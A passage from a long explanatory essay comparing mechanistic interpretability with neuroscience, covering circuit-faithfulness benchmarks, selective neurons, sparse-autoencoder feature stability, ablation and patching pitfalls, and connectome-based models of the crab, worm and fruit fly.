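An altered circuit could score higher than the planted one. On one InterpBench task, when zeros replaced the signals from removed parts, the worse circuit ranked higher in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Geng and colleagues think this happens because the remaining parts receive signals unlike those they normally get, so circuits that happen to tolerate the unusual signals score higher. When they restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

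The same problem occurs with circuits found by real search programs. Among circuits that four such programs found on the four ordinary tasks, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

However, Geng and colleagues define the better circuit by its answers, and two circuits can give the same answers in different ways. Their figures therefore show how often the score is wrong about a circuit's behaviour, and a circuit that passes could still differ from the planted one. They also measured those answers using replacement activity from other prompts, which probably makes that kind of replacement look better in the table than the others.

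### Are compiled networks too clean?

Tracr gives each variable its own directions, so its networks contain no superposition unless someone adds it. A sparse autoencoder then has no overlapping features to separate, and a method that does well on such a network could fail on a trained one, where features overlap. InterpBench has more natural weights, but its training forces each variable into an assigned part of the network and penalizes any effect of unassigned parts on the answer. Ordinary training does neither, so ordinary networks are probably more prone to self-repair after an ablation.

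In the results from Geng and colleagues, when the replacement signals came from other prompts, eight of the ten InterpBench tasks had error rates of 3% or less, while the lowest rate among the four ordinary tasks was 4.4%. This is what one would expect if clean networks make the methods look better than they are, although the tasks differ in other ways and one InterpBench task had the highest error rate of all.

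If a method can't find a planted circuit in a small, tidy network, Lazebnik's argument about the radio applies, unless the method relies on something that network lacks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rely on superposition. Artificial data with overlapping features are a fairer test of such methods. Success on a compiled network is weaker evidence than failure, because its builders designed it to run a short program with one variable in each place, and nobody knows how often trained networks work like that.

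## Selective neurons: from the grandmother cell to features

People who study a brain or an ordinary trained network must first decide what kind of part to look for, unlike the builders of a compiled network, who know which variables it contains and where each one sits. Neuroscientists started with single neurons and later turned to groups of them. Interpretability researchers also started with single units, but now mostly study features.

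### One neuron, one meaning

In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception, consisting of five "dogmas" that The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. The first is that describing what single nerve cells do and how they influence one another is enough to understand how the nervous system works. The fourth is that perception is linked to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, and that each of these few stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

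If Barlow was right, there might be a neuron for a particular person, such as your grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon removes every cell that encodes a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed similar cells, which he called "gnostic units".

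There was some evidence for the idea, since neurons respond selectively and later stages of the visual system respond to more complex things than earlier ones do. But researchers never agreed on what a grandmother cell was. It might respond only to your own grandmother or to any grandmother, and it might or might not respond to her voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a strict definition from Bowers, which requires that the neuron code for one familiar thing and not directly help represent anything else. Barwich says neuroscientists never disproved the idea and mostly forgot about it.

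Marr had a different objection to Barlow. He agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the neurons are doing, but he thought the first dogma left out the level of computation. Even with a full list of what every neuron responds to, we would not know what problem the brain is solving.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight patients. In a first session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Later they showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response, each six times.

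The later sessions produced 993 recordings, 343 of single neurons and 650 of small groups of neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, animal, place or object. The best-known neuron responded to all seven pictures showing only the actress Jennifer Aniston, and not significantly to any of the other 80 pictures. It fired about five spikes for each of those seven pictures and was otherwise almost silent. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. These neurons apparently respond to who is in a picture. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that researchers could use such neurons to tell which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture.

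Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some of the neurons responded to more than one person or object, and half an hour of pictures covers very little of what a person knows. They also argued that finding any responses in such a short time suggested that each neuron might respond to more than one thing. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to only one. Showing 94 of them would then produce responses in about 1% of the neurons, but 13% of the recordings showed a response. The comparison is rough, because many recordings combined several neurons and the researchers chose some pictures to suit the patient. Still, it suggests that a typical neuron responds to many things the patient was not shown.

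According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron was later found to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Calling it the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" may therefore be the same kind of mistake as calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor". Neuroscientists still disagree about what to call these cells. Barwich distinguishes them from grandmother cells, while a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that they are the same thing.

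The name also gives little information about the neuron's function. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so the patient probably did not need this neuron to see Aniston. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that such neurons help form long-term memories.

### Population codes and mixed selectivity

In a population code, information is spread over many neurons. Suppose one neuron fires most when an arm moves to the right, and less as the movement turns away from that direction. A half-strength response could mean that the arm is moving up and to the right, or down and to the right. A second neuron that fires most for upward movements would distinguish the two. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and others found a code of this kind for the direction of movement.

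In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and others analysed recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, and then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. Neuroscientists usually call a neuron selective for the task if its average response differs between the two tasks. To remove this selectivity, the researchers kept every neuron and added noise that made its average responses equal, while preserving differences between individual conditions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the task variables could still be decoded after this step, though they describe it inaccurately as excluding the selective neurons.

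Two invented neurons show why this need not destroy the information:

| Condition | Spikes from neuron 1 | Spikes from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, object A | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition, object B | 2 | 2 |
| Recall, object A | 10 | 2 |
| Recall, object B | 2 | 10 |

Both neurons average 6 spikes in each task, so neither is selective for the task. But their combined activity distinguishes the tasks, because they fire equally during recognition and differently during recall. In the monkeys, a decoder could also distinguish the tasks after the averages were made equal. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and improved as the monkeys had more to remember.

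Neuron 2 has what neuroscientists call nonlinear mixed selectivity. Its response depends on the combination of task and object, and isn't the sum of a task effect and an object effect. Such neurons may be useful. If another neuron must fire for "A during recognition or B during recall", it can copy neuron 2, but it can't get that response from a weighted sum of one neuron for the task and one for the object. Rigotti's group estimated that a large enough population like the one they recorded could support every possible division of the 24 conditions into two classes, while purely selective neurons could support far fewer. The estimate fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing matters for behaviour but doesn't prove it.

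*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares mixed selectivity to polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. It notes that interpretability researchers mainly want to undo the mixing, while neuroscientists also ask what it is good for. The two kinds of mixing may also differ. In superposition, features are simply added together, whereas Neuron 2 responds to a combination, so a sparse autoencoder would probably need a separate feature for "A during recognition".

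### Selective units in networks

Interpretability researchers have found units in artificial networks that resemble the brain's celebrity cells. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and his colleagues also mention earlier examples of selective units, including one for the sentiment of a text and another for aeroplanes.

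By then there was evidence that such units might not be the important ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ari Morcos and others found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance to the network's task. A unit may respond only to cats but matter little, because later layers give it tiny weights or because twenty other units carry the same information. However, David Bau and others later found units with an understandable meaning whose manipulation changed what the network did. So a researcher has to test each unit to find out whether it matters.

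### Do features come back?

Sparse autoencoders, which developed from a model of the visual cortex, were supposed to divide a network into better parts than its individual units. If the features they find are the network's real parts, two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting weights should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

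In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared across training runs. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature pointing in a similar direction, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

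The large apparent improvement over 30% is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, and probably from different definitions of a shared feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, counts a feature as shared only if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it both match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the weights that write it.

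The unstable features also contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from it and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly and did little harm to the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings, or fragments of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

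Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together span much the same directions from run to run, which suggests they are not just noise. A surveyor can describe every position on a map by distances north and east, or by distances north-east and north-west, and cover the same map without using any of the same directions. Similarly, different autoencoders seem to find the same region of activity but divide it up differently.

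More training data will not always settle which division is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, a method that only reconstructs the activity cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the earlier example of colours stored as arrows, if red and green always appeared in equal amounts, nothing in an autoencoder's training would lead it to represent them separately instead of as yellow.

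Researchers are trying to make features more stable across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and used them to build new autoencoders that explained nearly as much variance as the originals. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method improved agreement between runs. It also attributes the gains of an earlier remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, to the runs' shared starting weights.

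Agreement between runs is necessary for features to be the network's real parts, but it isn't sufficient. Heap and colleagues found easily described features in networks that had learned nothing, and several autoencoders might well agree on those too. Some conclusions may also survive even if the features change. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, matched features from different runs had an average cosine of only about 0.35, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. Yet a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the first came from varying the starting weights of the autoencoders and the second from varying those of the physics networks.

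### What silencing a part can show

Switching off a neuron, unit or feature is an obvious way to find out what it does, but the result can mislead. Hu and colleagues cite as a warning the 2015 experiments on zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and others. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but when researchers destroyed the region permanently, the song got worse and then recovered.

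A researcher who had done only the first experiment would probably have concluded that the region produces the song. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to other circuits, which stop working properly when they suddenly lose a normal input, even if they could function without it. Recovery could also mean that another region learned to perform the lost region's function, so the lesion alone doesn't settle the question either.

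In a network, the error can go the other way, and ablation can make a part look less important than it was. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right word and a later head adds 1. When researchers ablate the first head, the later one may add 3 instead. The score falls only from 4 to 3, so the first head looks a third as important as it was. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that later parts of language models partly compensate in this way, by an amount that varies from one input to another. This self-repair happens while the network processes a single prompt, without any learning, so a closer parallel to the finches' recovery would be to ablate a part and then train the network further.

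Researchers can also replace the activity of one part of a model with that part's activity on another prompt, a method they call patching. With Lindsey and colleagues' prompts about state capitals, copying all the last layer's activity from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt would make the model answer "Sacramento". This wouldn't show that the last layer determines which state a city is in, because it may only pass on the answer from earlier layers.

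Patching can even point to a direction that the network never uses. Suppose a layer contains two numbers:

- The first is 1 for Dallas and −1 for Oakland, but no later layer reads it.
- The second is read by later layers, but it is 0 for both cities.

The Dallas prompt is then the point (1, 0) and the Oakland prompt is (−1, 0). A researcher takes the Dallas prompt and replaces only its activity along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), with Oakland's. This moves the point to (0, −1). Later layers now receive −1 in the second coordinate, which had always been 0, and the answer may change. If it does, the diagonal would seem to carry the city's identity, although the network had never used it for that.

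### Five principles of inference

Hu and colleagues drew up five principles for getting from results like these to a claim about a mechanism. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how the researchers measured it. Patching, for instance, can give different answers depending on how the researchers corrupt the input and score the output. The principles are:

1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the same information is spread across the population, and someone who finds a population code should check whether a few neurons are enough.
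2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses. People's brains carry information about the category of an object in many visual areas, but only some of it predicts how they categorise the object.
3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. Researchers should state which operation they think it performs, and predict what an intervention will change and what it will leave alone.
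4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and then reconsider the original choice of part.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and others. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of its premotor cortex show activity that predicts the coming movement. When Li's team briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Both experiments were needed to show that each half can maintain the plan and that the intact half can restore the other.

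These principles are sensible, but they are less helpful for deciding when to stop. Hu and colleagues want researchers to apply them repeatedly and say that a single study may address only some of them, so almost any paper can claim to be part of the process. The third principle is the easiest to enforce, because a reader can check whether the researchers made a specific prediction. The experiment that replaced "Texas" features with "California" features and got "Sacramento" does well by that standard.

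### Did interpretability repeat neuroscience's path?

Hu and colleagues also claim that interpretability work on vision networks "has followed a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience. In both fields, researchers found selective cells or units and hoped these would explain recognition. Then they learned that selectivity and importance are different, and began to ask how whole populations work.

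The two histories are similar, but their events came in a different order. In neuroscience, researchers described face-selective neurons in 1972, and population coding was well established by the time of the face-stimulation experiments that Hu and colleagues cite, the earliest of which dates from 2006. In vision networks, researchers intervened on understandable units within about four years of the first reports of object detectors, because units are much easier to change than biological neurons. Interpretability researchers also did not move steadily away from single units. In 2020, two years after the work by Morcos, Olah and colleagues proposed studying them one at a time.

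Some of the similarity between the two histories also comes from interpretability researchers borrowing ideas from neuroscience throughout. Researchers also apply interpretability methods to brains. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a sparse autoencoder that separates the responses of dopamine neurons into one part for how valuable a stimulus is and another for how noticeable it is. They ask whether these are the ground-truth components, a question interpretability researchers also face with their own features.

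The claim is weakest on where each field ended up. Population codes led many neuroscientists to give up looking for one meaning per cell. Interpretability researchers gave up looking for one meaning per unit, but they kept Barlow's idea and applied it to directions in the activity of many units. An autoencoder's dictionary fits his fourth dogma better than most brain recordings do, because only a few of its very many features are active at once and each has a short description. The results on GPT-2 suggest that this approach works for the features that recur reliably. For the others, only the region they span together recurs reliably, and describing the population may be the best anyone can do.

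## Complete wiring diagrams: crab, worm and fly

Recordings can show what neurons respond to, but not how they connect. Neuroscientists have also traced the connections in a few small systems: a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters, the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, the brain of a fruit fly, and a piece of the mouse's visual cortex. Interpretability researchers start with all of a network's weights, so these are the biological cases closest to their own.

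### The crab's stomach rhythm

The cluster of 30 neurons, called the stomatogastric ganglion, controls movements of the animal's stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern that repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order:

1. The pacemaker group, made up of one AB neuron and two PD neurons, fires and inhibits the others.
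2. When the inhibition wears off, the single LP neuron fires a "rebound" burst.
3. The five to eight PY neurons start firing after LP does and stop after it. Then the pacemaker group fires again.

Researchers had worked out this circuit's connections long before anyone mapped a whole brain. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons. They simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven inhibitory synapses, and tried every combination of a limited set of options:

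- five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY: 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations
- five strengths for each of four synapses, and six for each of the three synapses onto PY: 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations

That makes 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits. The synapses ranged from absent to strong enough to largely determine the receiving neuron's voltage. The researchers counted a circuit as normal if it was within two standard deviations of the average from recordings of 99 lobsters on 15 measures. For example, its cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

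| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also normal on all 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and the strengths of six of the seven synapses covered the full range from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of circuits within 10% of a chosen one on all 15 measures, and the strengths of most synapses in this group still covered the full range.

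Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms, and some produced no proper rhythm. So you can infer little about the strengths of the synapses from a normal rhythm. Nor can you predict the rhythm from a wiring diagram marked with all those strengths, unless you also know how each neuron behaves.

The 2.2% figure depends on which synapse strengths and neurons the researchers chose to try, so it is not the chance that a random circuit works. The simulations also show only that very different circuits could produce the same rhythm. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. There is some evidence from animals, though. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the electrical currents of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between individuals.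 Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, describe further evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target, which would let an animal reach a normal rhythm with many combinations of the two.

Later models also produce similar rhythms from widely different parameters. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range within one set of very similar pyloric rhythms. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a neural network to estimate which settings of 31 parameters fit data from the crab, because trying every combination would be impossible.

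*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so many settings must give the same output. The paper adds that researchers can tell these circuits apart by disturbing them. For instance, if a researcher injects current into one neuron, the shift in the timing of the others can reveal how strongly the neurons are connected.

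### One circuit, many rhythms

The pyloric circuit produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. These chemicals don't change which neurons connect to which, so to predict the rhythm you need to know which neuromodulators are present as well as the wiring diagram.

Prinz and colleagues did not simulate neuromodulators, but they pointed out that fewer of their circuits might pass if each also had to work properly under a variety of them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a study from 2025, added a neuromodulatory current to every neuron in a version of the Prinz model. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own currents. This is a problem for explaining a circuit from its connectome, which shows the synapses but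 not those currents.

### The worm's missing signals

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, made from electron microscope images. The worm is convenient to map because researchers can identify each of its 302 neurons, and the connections are much the same in every worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the first map left a major gap in the ventral cord, which other researchers had filled by assuming, without good reason, that a few neurons were typical of the rest. According to the paper, wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

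Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals pass between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under one colour of light and glow when they are active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at a single neuron and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

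Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. That is a minimum, because many other pairs responded sometimes, but too inconsistently to pass. A response also doesn't imply a direct connection, since the signal may have travelled through other neurons.

The wiring diagram partly predicted the responses. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons got longer. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, while some pairs that should hardly have affected each other responded strongly.

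For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's neurons so that signals could take every path through the wiring. They set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Across all pairs of neurons, the explained variance was below 0, meaning the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

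One problem is that a map of synapses doesn't reliably show what a connection does. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but excites it with another. The researchers then fitted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to their measurements, without adding new connections, and the predictions improved but were still poor.

Another problem is that worms also send signals outside their synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release. These worms had a smaller proportion of reliable responses, and their responses matched the wiring diagram better, though still not well.

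The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neurons that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 other pairs in which one neuron reliably responded to the other in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, so they can't all be slow changes in background conditions.

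The poor fit between wiring and responses depends partly on the simulation, which had to assume how quickly neurons react, among other things. The worms were also unusual, since the researchers had immobilised them for the recordings and the engineered strain crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less when free to move. But RID's effect on distant neurons doesn't depend on the simulation, and it disappears when the proposed mechanism is removed. It is less clear how far the finding applies to other animals, because neuropeptides have much further to drift in a large brain. In a trained network, one unit can affect another only through the connections.

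### Simulating a worm

Randi and colleagues used the measured responses in simulations to predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were better than those made from the wiring diagram. Measuring the responses requires a separate experiment for each neuron, and it can miss effects that appear only when several neurons are active at once.

Researchers now use the atlas to check their models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, stimulates the main neurons of its model one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the measured one. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state that favours crawling forwards. The model covers only the premotor neurons, which help control movement.

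Researchers have made many attempts to simulate the worm's brain and behaviour together, including an open project called OpenWorm. *The digital sphinx* connects a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. In one of the paper's public reviews, in August 2026, 40 years after White's map, the reviewer described the attempts to simulate the worm as "largely unsatisfying". The reviewer also thought it unclear which biological quantities modellers should measure, and in how much detail.

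### A fly brain with one free parameter

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, it contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a very simple simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, it sends an input proportional to the number of synapses between them, positive or negative depending on the chemical it probably releases. The input soon fades, and while it lasts the voltage changes like this:

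rate of change of voltage = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) ÷ 20 milliseconds

If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A steady input of 10 millivolts would push the voltage towards −42, so the neuron would fire, but an input of 5 would raise it only to −47, which is too low. Every neuron follows the same rule, and the model has only one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. The researchers took all the other numbers from the connectome or from earlier studies.

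The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at a moderate rate made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

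They also compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, in which they or others had used light to activate or silence particular types of neuron:

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating these types extends the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Five of these types are necessary for feeding on sugar | 3 of 5 |
| In a wider screen, activating these types extends the proboscis | 10 of 11 |
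| In the same screen, activating these types has no effect | 91 of 95 |
| Silencing these types makes flies less likely to drink water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing these types makes no difference to drinking | 4 of 5 |

In the wider screen, the model was right about 101 of 106 types (95%), but that score mostly reflects how few types had any effect. Only 14 did, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types (87%). The model's main success was finding 10 of the 14. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen.

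A few of the predictions were new. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model also correctly predicted the effects of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the first group activates it strongly. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, but nobody had tested that explanation in a fly.

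Neurons in the model never fire without input, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect, because there is no activity to reduce. The model therefore missed a neuron type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the importance of a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm atlas and expect their model to do badly wherever such signals are important.

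### What the fly's eye was trained to do

Another way to fill in what a connectome leaves out is to use knowledge of what the circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome gave the researchers which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. They still had to find 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. They set these by training the model to detect motion in video, as engineers train an artificial network.

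The researchers gave the model no recordings of neural activity, then compared its predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction from a group of trained models was correct for all 32 neuron types whose preference was already known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors. These results were impressive, though the answers had already been published when the researchers built the model.

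Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which mattered. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still accurately predicted preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but did badly on the direction of motion, which required both the wiring and the training.

Even the wiring and the task together did not settle everything. The researchers trained 50 models on the same connectome, and these fell into three groups according to how they used a type of neuron called T4c:

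| What T4c responds to in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The models that predicted the wrong preferred direction for T4c were less than half a percent worse at the task, so performance alone would be a weak reason to reject them. But the groups of models also differed in how two types of neuron that feed into T4c responded to light. In models where T4c preferred upward motion, one type responded to brighter light and the other to dimmer light, and in models where it preferred downward motion, these responses were reversed. Measuring T4c's preferred direction in a real fly is therefore enough to choose the models that are also right about the other two types.

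The approach probably works best when each neuron connects to only a few others, because there are fewer connection strengths to guess. The researchers checked this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's pattern of connections, but not the strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections were present, the activity of matching units had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, it was only 0.38. When they also gave the copy a rough estimate of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every percentage tested.

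Other researchers have used the fly's wiring to predict results that no one had yet measured. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, proposed that six types of neuron help the fly see shapes, and predicted what each should respond to. This is a harder test than matching published results. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) treats the connectome as a guide to which experiments to do. Its analysis finds small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another, even though paths between neurons in the fly brain are short. It says that researchers will have to disturb the neurons to find out how far signals spread.

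### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for food, with a flickering picture of its brain shown alongside. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly".

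According to Preserving Hope, the system combines the brain model from Shiu and colleagues with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. It works in a loop:

1. Something happens to the virtual fly, such as a leg touching sugar, and this activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon selected by hand, and turns it into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
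4. Controllers that other researchers had already built into the virtual body carry out the command, which changes what the fly senses.

So the brain model selects among a few behaviours, but it doesn't move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of the work of controlling the legs, and the system includes none of them. Preserving Hope argues that a short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could replace the whole connectome, and the video would look much the same. Eon's description is more careful than its announcement. In it, Eon calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" and says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

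Connecting the two models was useful engineering, but it adds little evidence about the brain model. The tests on real flies are much better evidence, particularly the one with shuffled connections, because they show that the model's success depends on the wiring. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and ways to check such claims.

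Several neuroscientists responded with a parody, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), in which they connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated animal walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can behave like an animal without working like one.

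They had not trained the worm brain, and they suspected that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, since all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs. One reviewer asked them to test this. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped. The experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's work, because Eon's fly used ready-made controllers. But it does show that realistic movement is poor evidence that a model's brain is right, especially when another part of the model has learned to produce the movement.

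### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Many of these difficulties come from not knowing enough about the animal. In an artificial network, researchers can know every weight and activation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to find the one correct explanation, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and it computes XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1).

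An even smaller, invented network shows how two explanations can fit. It has two units, P and Q. P adds the inputs A and B. Q also adds them, but then subtracts 0.5 and sets any negative result to zero. The output is 3P − 4Q, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

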